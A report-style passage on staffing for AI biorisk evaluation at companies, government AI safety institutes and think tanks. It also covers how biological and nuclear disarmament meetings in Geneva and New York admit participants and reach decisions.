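OpenAI relies on some of the same outsiders. It lists SecureBio's virology test among the independent assessments that supplemented its own tests of GPT-5, and it also arranged an outside assessment of whether that model could plan laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio scientists questioned a version of that later model without the usual safeguards. Using one tester makes rival companies' models easier to compare, but a weakness in SecureBio's methods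 could affect several companies' judgements.

Outside testers depend on the company for access and time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters turned off. A week is long enough to run prepared tests and question the model manually, but too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers. Government institutes also test models, and OpenAI has worked with the US institute on chemical and biological evaluations.

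Google DeepMind reports more partners but gives less detail about testing. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over 12 months. Some of these are for detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, so probably far fewer partners tested models for dangerous abilities.

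### How long people stay

None of the nine advertisements sets a limit on how long someone may hold the job. An OPCW inspector normally has to leave within seven years, and a diplomat expects to move to another post, but a biologist at an AI company could in principle stay for decades. The teams are too new for anyone to have done so. In July 2026, Anthropic described its weapons investigation team as an "emerging function" that still needed to become a rigorous programme. Outsiders cannot calculate how long staff stay on average.

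People who stay at a company may still change subject. When a team changes its focus, as the Frontier Red Team did, a specialist might have to move to another team to keep working on biology, much as a ministry's expert may have to turn down a new posting to keep working on disarmament.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was the most widely discussed departure of 2026. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to build AI systems that improve themselves. Hopkins (2026) reports in the newsletter commentary *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first major stage of building a model. He therefore helped build models rather than test them for biological risk, so his resignation is weak evidence about how long biorisk staff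 stay.

The best-known reply came from Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A serving diplomat who publicly agreed with such an attack on the government would probably soon lose the job. AI companies seem to allow more open disagreement, at least in this case, and outsiders can learn about arguments that a ministry would keep private.

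Coxon stayed three years, about as long as many diplomatic postings, but he left for a different reason. A ministry moves its diplomats on a schedule, whether or not they agree with its policy, so it can choose a successor in advance. The departing officer usually still works for the same government and can answer questions. A researcher who resigns in protest may leave with little notice, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from discussing their old work with a new employer.

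The State Department's layoffs in July 2025 are in some ways a closer comparison because they also removed experienced people outside any normal rotation, although in that case the employer made the decision. An AI company that lost its main virologist would still have the tests, training data and written thresholds, but it would need someone else who could tell when a model's answer sounded confident but was wrong.

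## Who does biorisk work at AI safety institutes and think tanks

AI safety institutes and think tanks compete with AI companies for biologists. The institutes hire them to test models for governments, while think tanks hire them to design tests, advise officials and train newcomers. The institutes pay less than the companies and restrict who may apply.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer. The institute has recruited its policy, operations and strategy staff from the prime minister's office, the national security community and private companies.

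Few of the AI Security Institute's leaders became known for work in biological security. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. An interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His successor, named in August 2026, is Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI and technology company founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

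The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* describes the institute's chemical and biological team as unusually interdisciplinary. Virologists and bacteriologists work there with machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and people with long experience of chemical and biological weapons policy. These policy specialists probably resemble the members of a treaty delegation more closely than anyone else in AI biorisk work.

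The advertisement, which closed in September 2026, is for a virologist to help design tests and judge whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or only sounds plausible. Candidates need a doctorate in a field such as virology or microbiology, or equivalent practical experience, and experience assessing the risks of research that someone could misuse. They don't need to be machine-learning researchers. Knowledge of the BWC and experience at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which sent three people to the BWC session in August 2025, are advantages. Britain may therefore draw on the same laboratory for its treaty advisers and its AI testers.

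The institute can employ people of almost any nationality in many of its technical jobs, but this virologist must pass two levels of security vetting. The first normally requires five years' residence in Britain and the second around ten, so a foreign virologist who arrived three years ago would probably not qualify. Candidates without a clearance can still apply, because the institute sponsors them through the process.

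The institute pays a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance", and most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. Even the maximum is worth less than 200,000 US dollars at the 2025 exchange rate, while Anthropic advertised a similar job for a biologist at 300,000 dollars or more.

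### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department.

CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, which has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's yearly allocation at 10 million dollars, about an eighth of the British budget. The funding ratios differ partly because Transformer includes a temporary loan.

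The centre's chemical and biological team tests both general-purpose models and specialised ones that predict or design biological molecules. Two job notices from before the centre was last renamed show who it wanted for each kind of testing.

In May 2026, NIST advertised for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, at a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The lower grade required a year of work on chemical and biological security tests of AI systems, and either a degree in biology, chemistry or a related subject or an equivalent mix of courses and experience. Candidates also had to hold a current top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material. A university virologist without a clearance could not apply, whereas the British institute would have sponsored the clearance. The American rule favours people who already work for the military,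 the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or their contractors.

The other notice, for someone to test specialised biological models, asked for a record of research on such models, including "numerous relevant scientific publications". NIST did not accept education as a substitute for experience. Applicants also had to demonstrate "customer service", because the job belongs to the government's information technology category. The appointment could be extended for up to four years without a new competition. However, the person hired might first have to serve a trial year, after which the job would end unless the agency certified that keeping them served the public interest.

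Both notices used a fast hiring procedure for occupations in which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. But by 30 September, none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page was hiring. The centre employs only US citizens, who work in Washington and San Francisco.

CAISI can borrow expertise from elsewhere in government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that includes specialists from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The centre has also planned to take guest researchers and work with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These arrangements can give a small team access to a scientist it could not afford to hire, but the scientist's main employer can ask for that time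 back.

#### Changes of leadership

In April 2026 the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to the commerce secretary. NIST's director then took over as acting head. Most diplomatic postings last longer than either Burns or Fall served.

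In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress inconvenient test results. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

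The centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June, which makes its work hard to judge from outside. Transformer points out that two recent safety documents, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The difference in staff may explain this, but the American testers could also have reported problems privately.

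#### Biosecurity staff at the White House

By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, former officials said in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody worked only on biological security. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

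The former officials spoke anonymously, and one had worked only for Biden. A White House official did not answer questions about the staffing changes but said the administration was strengthening Biden-era policy, which it considered technically limited despite the large staff that wrote it. OpenAI has been briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A government with few experts of its own is less able to tell whether these briefings leave something out.

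### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and its staff can demand information from companies and seek fines, so it needs lawyers and investigators alongside scientists.

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 staff when the Commission advertised for more.

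In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, the European Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts in 2027 for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The call lists ten kinds of technology specialist. Only one entry mentions chemical and biological expertise, as an example of a "risk area" alongside cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so the office could fill all the posts without hiring a biologist.

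Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and take a multiple-choice test used for contract staff across the EU institutions. Passing does not guarantee a job. Contracts start at one year and can be extended to a total of six, so the office may lose experienced staff even sooner than the OPCW does.

The EU AI Office's job postings in 2025 offered salaries equivalent to 55,000 to 120,000 dollars, taxed at low rates. A Brussels policy researcher told Transformer that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission also informally tries to balance nationalities. At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's AI safety institute in 2025.

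| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Less than a third of the British number | More than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit |
| Who may apply | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs; long UK residence for the virologist | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Security clearance | Sponsored after selection for the virologist | Needed in advance for the lead biologist | None stated in the 2026 call |
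| Advertised pay | £65,000–145,000 (virologist) | $121,785–197,200 (lead biologist) | $55,000–120,000 (2025 postings) |

#### Buying expertise from outside

The AI Office has bought much of its biological expertise from contractors. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The tender valued this contract at 1.8 million euros out of a total of about 9 million. The group will describe how attackers might use AI, write tests for those scenarios and assess advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio provides the biological expertise. Other members include SaferAI, which models risks, and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

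This was SecureBio's second large government contract, after one from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission and the companies it regulates now rely on the same small group of biologists, so the Commission's check on a company could miss the same dangers the company did. The arrangement still makes sense while so few people can do the work.

### Japan's institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM and at an insurance company. The institute had roughly 30 staff in late 2025, when the government planned to expand it towards the size of its British counterpart. Its best-known publications are general guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, which require more expertise in software than in disease, so Japanese diplomats with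 questions about pathogens might get better answers from the health ministry.

### Where the institutes' staff came from

None of the four institutes publishes the share of its staff who came from industry, universities or defence laboratories. The British and American institutes explicitly aimed to hire people with experience at frontier AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Less than three months after its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years of such experience, though this total doesn't show how many people had it.

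The AI Office has recruited from a similar network. Early members of its safety unit came from Oxford, RAND, Google and the British institute. These moves spread knowledge of how testing works, but they also mean that many of the people who check AI companies learned the job at those companies or working alongside them.

### Eight think tanks and research organisations

Some biorisk organisations outside government first worked on disease, others on AI or weapons. The table groups eight of them by original focus and gives the training of one founder or prominent leader at each.

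| Organisation | Grew out of | Founder or leader | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity | Tom Inglesby, director | Medicine |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | Kevin Esvelt, co-founder | Biochemistry |
| IBBIS | Biosecurity, through NTI | Piers Millett, first executive director | Microbiology, then international security |
| NTI's biological programme | Nuclear arms control | Jaime Yassif, who has led the programme | Biophysics |
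| RAND | Military research | Jason Matheny, president from 2022 | Public health and economics |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Work on extreme risks, including AI and pandemics | Cassidy Nelson, who built up its biosecurity work | Medicine |
| GovAI | AI governance | Allan Dafoe, founder | Political science |
| Concordia AI | AI safety and governance | Brian Tse, founder | Unknown; earlier worked on AI policy |

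Doctors and biologists are prominent at the organisations that grew out of biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins centre opened in 1998 to prepare American cities and hospitals for a biological attack. IBBIS, based in Geneva, works on screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers do not send dangerous sequences to the wrong customer. Its first director had been deputy head of the BWC's support unit, an unusual background in this group.

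GovAI and Concordia AI began by studying how governments and companies should manage powerful AI in general, and came to biology when biological weapons became one of the most concrete dangers to analyse. Concordia AI works from Beijing, so it can follow Chinese companies and policy more closely than the others can.

One person per organisation cannot represent a whole staff, particularly at RAND, which employs well over a thousand people in many disciplines. The table also doesn't show collaboration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026) contains three papers written for a meeting of more than 50 experts. One author worked on global risks, one on AI policy, and one was the AI and national security lead at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb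 founded the federation in 1945.

Pairing specialists in this way is easier than finding one person who knows both fields and also understands government. A March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, discussed the shortage of such people. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw a "near absence of human capital working at the public-private intersection". It also notes that AI's effect on biology was a niche subject two years earlier. A doctorate takes longer than that, so most of today's staff trained for something else.

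### Fellowships as a way in

Fellowships let people change fields without first finding an employer willing to take a risk on them. A biologist can spend several months on an AI project, produce a paper or a test, and meet people who might offer them a permanent job.

The Astra Fellowship, run by the Constellation Institute in Berkeley, California, is one route from another career into AI safety. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes it as a research accelerator meant to make hiring easier and less uncertain. It pays its fellows a stipend, and most of its projects concern AI safety in general. Wallich, who managed its relaunch, had earlier helped develop training at the British institute that reached over 400 civil servants. The UN disarmament fellowship has only 25 places, though a fellowship is a much larger commitment than a course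 for civil servants.

The Johns Hopkins centre's Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, which began in 2012, takes about 30 people a year. Fellows keep their jobs and meet a few times during the year, mostly in the United States, so the programme covers travel but pays no salary. It suits a scientist or official who already works on disease and wants to learn policy. The Horizon fellowship in Washington is closer to a first job in government. It pays specialists in AI or biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, usually for one or two years.

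Anyone can apply directly to Astra or Horizon, whereas a government has to nominate a UN disarmament fellow. Open applications help outsiders who have no contacts in a ministry. But newcomers who need a visa, or who cannot move to California or Washington for months, may find the UN's route easier if their government supports them.

### Who pays

Governments and companies pay for some of this work through contracts, and philanthropy has paid for much of the rest. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has given grants to RAND, the Johns Hopkins centre, NTI and GovAI, among many others.

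Coefficient Giving looks for important, neglected problems that extra money could help solve. Engineered pandemics meet these conditions fairly well. Companies have little commercial reason to study an attack that may never happen, and government budgets tend to rise after an outbreak and then fall. Philanthropists can pay for a team years before a ministry sees the need for it. SecureBio could bid for public contracts in 2025 partly because a community of biologists already knew how to test AI models.

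Funders influence which skills organisations hire for. A grant to measure how much a model helps an attacker creates jobs for biologists who can write tests and statisticians who can analyse the results, while a grant for policy work in Washington creates jobs for people who know Congress. Far fewer grants seem to require someone who has negotiated a treaty, which may help explain why former disarmament diplomats are rare on these staffs.

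Critics object that a few donors with similar views have too much influence over what counts as a serious risk. Politico brought this argument to a wide audience in 2023 with its reporting on Open Philanthropy's support for AI policy staff in Washington. Critics say the money draws attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. They also point to ties with the industry, such as Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic.

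The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting and report. It also helped to convene the experts, and one of its employees wrote one of the three background papers. The federation discloses all of this and says the views are the authors' own. The participants disagreed about how much AI helps an attacker, so the funding probably affected the choice of topic more than the conclusions.

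Even the journalism depends on some of the same donors. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, and the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher. Transformer discloses both in its articles. Its staff numbers are fairly easy to check against official figures, but its judgements about which institute deserves a larger budget warrant more caution.

Public money would reduce this dependence, but it has drawbacks. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says federal pay tops out at around $250,000 and calls government hiring slow and bureaucratic. A government can also cut a team after an election, as happened to the White House biosecurity staff.

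### How many people work in the field

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. He listed organisations and estimated how many staff each had, so the total depends on his list and on what he counted as safety. A single company, Anthropic, told Axios in July 2026 that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. The total may have grown a lot since McAleese's count, or Anthropic may define safety work more broadly than he did.

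His estimate does not separate out people who work on biology, and neither do most of the institutes' own figures. If the British institute still had about 250 staff in 2026, the American one had at most about 80. Adding the 40 or so in the EU's safety unit gives roughly 370 people, including those who work on cyber attacks, run the offices or deal with ministers. By comparison, 479 people represented states at a single BWC session in August 2025, though most of them also covered other subjects.

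The 370 probably include dozens of biologists at most. Chemistry and biology is one of six teams at the American centre, and the British team includes programmers and policy specialists. Departures matter more in a group this small. The move of two people from the AI Office to Britain was worth reporting, while few people at the BWC would notice two delegates changing posts.

Age, training and nationality are harder to establish. Surveys of the AI safety field usually recruit volunteers through its forums, newsletters and fellowships, so they probably over-represent young researchers who identify with the movement. A virologist who joined a government institute from a hospital, or a weapons expert with a top-secret clearance, may never see the questionnaire or prefer not to answer it. Hiring rules give firmer information about nationality. Everyone at the American centre is a US citizen,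 and the AI Office recruits only EU citizens, so scientists from most of the BWC's 189 states parties cannot work at either.

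## Where disarmament diplomats meet and who may enter

Each of the BWC's 189 states parties can send anyone it chooses to the treaty's meetings. An AI company has no right to attend. Its staff, however much they know about biological risk, would need a government or another organisation to bring them in. Only states make decisions at the other weapons talks too, but those talks take place in four different cities and their rules sometimes differ.

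### A year of meetings in four cities

| City | Meeting | Timing and length | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | BWC Working Group | 15 days a year; in 2026, a week each in February, August and December | Consensus |
| Geneva | BWC Meeting of States Parties | Three days in December | Consensus |
| Geneva | Conference on Disarmament | 24 weeks a year, in three parts | Consensus |
| The Hague | OPCW conference | Five days, usually in November | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote |
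| New York | General Assembly's disarmament committee | Four to five weeks from early October | Majority vote |
| New York | NPT Review Conference | Four weeks, about every five years | Consensus in practice |
| Vienna | General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency | One week in September | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote |

Geneva hosts the most disarmament meetings. The Conference on Disarmament, which has 65 member states, negotiated the CWC and worked on the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but has produced no treaty since. It still meets for almost half the year, so many countries keep an ambassador in Geneva for it, and the same ambassador often covers the BWC. BWC members hold a review conference about every five years, and the next is due in 2027. Some governments insist that only a review conference can make decisions for the treaty.

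The OPCW's Executive Council meets in The Hague three times a year between the annual conferences. The 35 governments on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board usually meet in Vienna five times a year and discuss the inspectors' reports. NPT parties hold preparatory meetings in the years before a review conference. The last preparatory meeting before the 2026 review conference ended on 9 May 2025 with little hope that the conference would agree on a document, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025).

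When these meetings overlap, they draw on the same people. In August 2025 the BWC Working Group met in the same building as talks on a plastics treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that attendance fell on the session's first Thursday as delegates left to help their colleagues at the plastics talks.

### Five days in December 2025

Richard Guthrie of CBW Events has reported on BWC meetings since 2006. He attends as an observer from a non-governmental organisation (NGO), so he can watch the public sessions but relies on delegates to learn what happens in closed ones. His reports on the working group's seventh session, from 8 to 12 December 2025, follow the chair's 29-page draft through the week.

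On Monday, after the UN disarmament chief's video message, Ambassador Meyer discouraged general statements so that delegates would start on the text. They went through it paragraph by paragraph, agreeing some and "parking" others for later. The first pages were mostly factual and went quickly, but then delegates began to disagree. Western European delegations thought the word "encourage" already made clear that an activity was optional, while Russia wanted the text to call it "voluntary" as well. The United States had supported a set of Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists in 2022, but now refused to endorse them unless the paragraph also mentioned other guidelines.

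Tuesday was slower. After six hours in the main room, the delegates moved to a side room for an evening session. Meyer had planned to continue until 11 pm, but tiredness and computer trouble ended the session at 9 pm, with the delegates on page 8.

On Wednesday the delegations covered about a page and a half. By then Meyer was using a method Canada had suggested, in which an amendment failed if only one delegation wanted it. Germany had lost a proposal this way on Tuesday. It came back with supporters on Wednesday, but Meyer refused to reopen a paragraph that the delegations had already agreed on.

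Thursday went better, and by the end of another evening session the group had reached page 18. It spent much of the day on a fund for scientific cooperation. Canada and Sweden had instructions from their capitals to accept only voluntary contributions. South Africa explained that its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult but allowed it to pay a fixed share. Explaining the subject better could not have settled this, because the Canadian and Swedish delegates would have needed new instructions.

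Delegates spent almost all of Friday on the proposed body for cooperation and assistance, especially the membership and duties of its steering group. A Pakistani diplomat gathered small groups to look for compromises, but when the meeting closed at 17.49 the delegates had only just reached page 21. They had agreed on about half of the draft, and Meyer announced an extra session for February.

The Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday and closed the same day, before it could discuss anything of substance, because Russia objected to the rules on observers. A break scheduled for 20 minutes lasted 90 and did not resolve the dispute. The United States held a side event that day on President Trump's proposed AI system for verification, where delegates could discuss AI in some detail. Under Secretary DiNanno attended.

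### Where a technical fact can enter

The August 2025 session had given delegates much more opportunity to discuss facts. Its programme gave two days to each of five topics, and delegates could discuss a subject without having to agree on wording. By lunchtime on the second day of the science discussion, no delegation wanted to speak, so lack of time was not the main problem. Only one government, Russia, had submitted a paper on the topic.

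The BWC's support unit and the chair can also introduce facts. In August 2025 the unit estimated that a new group on verification, meeting for 20 days a year, would cost about 600,000 US dollars, or roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Meyer, the chair, opened the August 2026 session by mentioning recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

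Once drafting begins, a fact is useful only if a delegation can turn it into wording. In August 2026, for example, delegates disagreed about whether "biannual" in an older decision meant twice a year or every two years. Nobody's policy depended on the answer, and everyone could verify it by checking the other five official languages. All five had "every two years", so the delegates corrected the English.

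Some delegates want the text to be "technology-agnostic", meaning that it names no particular technology and so will not go out of date. The result of a test on one company's model would have no place in such a text, but it could still persuade a delegate that the treaty needs its own scientists.

Delegates also need to know how to use scientific advice. Before the 2022 review conference, several organisations taught diplomats how such advice works. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie estimates that perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending by February 2026, because the rest had rotated to other posts.

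### Who may enter, speak and stay

The access rules for the December 2025 meetings are in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's guide for participants, *Seventh Session of the Working Group* (2025).

| Participant | Access |
|---|---|
| State party | May speak and take part in decisions |
| State that has signed but not ratified | May speak but not take part in decisions |
| Any other state | May apply to the meeting for observer status |
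| International organisation | May apply to the meeting for observer status |
| NGO or university | May register to attend public sessions |
| Company | No category |

An NGO has to send the support unit a letter on its official letterhead, naming everyone who will attend. If it is new to the BWC, it also has to describe its work and its earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament. Each person then registers online with a passport or identity card and a copy of the letter. The deadline was 21 November, 17 days before the first meeting.

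Electronic boards outside each room show whether a session is public or private. Only states parties may attend private sessions. The UN broadcasts public ones online, so an AI company's biologists could watch from California without registering. As of 21 August 2025, all the informal consultations at that month's session had been open to NGOs. A year later, when the text was nearly finished, delegates spent most of two days in private small groups, so outside experts saw less of the talks as delegates chose the final wording.

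NGOs may attend formal debates but not join in. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) for the Meeting of States Parties set aside an informal session on Tuesday for their statements, but the meeting had already closed on Monday. Russia has objected for years to observers addressing BWC meetings, and at one session it questioned whether intergovernmental organisations could officially present their views, CBW Events reports. Other delegations want more outside expertise at the meetings. Russia replied in August 2025 that the NGOs were still there and had submitted more papers than the governments had.

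Getting a side event onto the programme is easier, but organisers still need approval from the chair and vice-chairs, and building work has left few rooms free.

A company's best route is probably a national delegation, because governments choose their own delegates. South Korea brought someone from a biotechnology industry body in August 2025. Company staff could also be invited to speak at another organisation's side event, or attend with an NGO or university willing to name them in its letter.

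Access elsewhere depends on the body. NGOs can attend the OPCW's yearly conference with its approval, and the General Assembly's disarmament committee sets aside time to hear from them. The OPCW's Executive Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, where governments discuss possible violations, normally meet in private.

### What consensus does to new subjects

Consensus means that a decision passes if no state objects, even if some states dislike it. Meyer often told delegates that they were looking for a text everyone could live with. A state's agreement to a single paragraph is provisional, since the state may withdraw it if the whole document fails.

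Under this rule, a new subject needs the agreement of every government present. Over the years, delegates have also linked the BWC's proposed science body to the proposed body for cooperation and assistance, so neither is likely to pass alone. A dispute about who may pay into an aid fund can therefore delay scientific advice on AI.

Disputed text also tends to shrink. In the last week of the 2022 review conference, diplomats kept cutting detail from the paragraph on reviewing science until only a short promise remained. Guthrie calls this "consensus by deletion". Older wording has an advantage because governments have already accepted it, and some delegations return to the language of the 1972 treaty whenever they disagree.

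Many governments defend the consensus rule. An outvoted country may feel no duty to carry out the result, and small states can use the rule to protect themselves from larger ones. Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections, but other countries have used the rule too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on BWC verification, and the talks stopped although several other countries wanted to continue.

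Voting allowed the OPCW to expand its work despite Russian opposition. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The new work went ahead, but Russia has never accepted it. The General Assembly's disarmament committee can also take up a new subject by majority vote, although its resolutions do not bind states.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

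The NPT parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Their president, Ambassador Viet, circulated a first draft very early. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this brought the parties remarkably close to agreement. But the fourth draft failed on the last day, and UN News (2026) reports that Viet began his closing press conference at nine that evening.

The main dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball. Viet chose not to force a public confrontation. He then asked the parties to at least agree to improve how they review the treaty, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation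 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

It is hard to blame the conference's failure on one country. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* concludes that no single state blocked consensus but treats the American position on Iran as a key reason. Chatham House thinks another dispute, such as the one over Ukraine or North Korea, might have ended the conference if the one over Iran had not.

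Negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft dated the day before the conference ended, according to *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026). InDepthNews reports that the removed passage concerned AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. If so, one government's objection was enough to have it removed. But InDepthNews is a weaker source than the conference's own papers, and its account does not explain who finally decided to cut the passage.

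The last draft dropped the paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries and all references to North Korea's weapons programme, as well as the text on AI, so AI was not singled out. These cuts did not save the document, but a president trying to save one has good reason to remove whatever is in dispute, and a new subject with few committed defenders is easy to give up.

Shaw and colleagues argue that consensus diplomacy discourages bold and timely action on new technology. They have an interest in this conclusion because they are promoting a separate forum for AI companies, governments and weapons experts, but what happened at the conference supports it. Still, losing the passage mattered less than it may seem, because it was reportedly about nuclear command, not about AI helping someone to make a weapon, and it would have had no standing anyway once the whole document failed.

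### The BWC Working Group in December 2026

The BWC group has come much closer to an agreed text. At the February 2026 session, Meyer limited delegations to three minutes for their first comment on a paragraph and two for their second. By the end of the session they had agreed on about 75 per cent of the draft, at least informally, and by the end of August the figure was 93.5 per cent.

The proposed science body would include a large review group open to all states parties and a committee of up to 25 independent experts, which would do most of the detailed work. The review group would report to governments every year.

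The percentages understate how hard the remaining work is, because Meyer set aside the hardest questions so that delegates could make progress on the rest. The questions he set aside include economic sanctions, the powers of the yearly Meeting of States Parties, and whether the new bodies must themselves work by consensus. Delegations can also withdraw their informal agreement. On the first day of the August session, several declined to confirm paragraphs that they had accepted in earlier consultations, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

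A week before that session, ministers from Iran and Russia agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. On the session's last day, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, said he was still optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The tenth and final planned session opened on 7 December, with five working days left and no agreed report. Hürriyet Daily News reported the same day that delegates were still discussing the science body, cooperation and a path towards verification. The group's mandate will run out if they do not adopt a report. If they do adopt one, the 2027 review conference will have to approve it and may reopen the text.

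### What attendance costs a small state

A capital-based official would spend 43 working days in three cities to attend every day of the BWC meetings planned for 2026, the NPT conference and a five-day OPCW conference. The BWC meetings alone require three trips to Geneva. The government also has to pay for the travel, arrange Swiss visas where necessary and find someone to do the official's normal job.

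Additional meetings make planning harder. The group decided on its February 2026 session only two months ahead, and Meyer held informal consultations about once a month between sessions. In August 2026 he divided the remaining disputes among seven groups, five of which met on the same Wednesday. Several delegations had only one person available most of the time, and some small delegations said privately that they could not follow everything.

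The BWC's sponsorship programme pays for some experts from developing countries to attend. States parties created it in 2011 and renewed it in 2022. The support unit runs it with voluntary contributions, in consultation with the chair and vice-chairs. In August 2026 it brought 33 experts to Geneva with money from Britain, Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the European Union.

A sponsored expert can be a small delegation's only scientist. But the programme depends on donors from year to year, and governments have to plan well ahead. Applications for all the 2025 meetings closed on 31 March, more than eight months before the December session. A ministry that realised in the autumn that it needed a biologist in Geneva would have had to pay for the trip itself.

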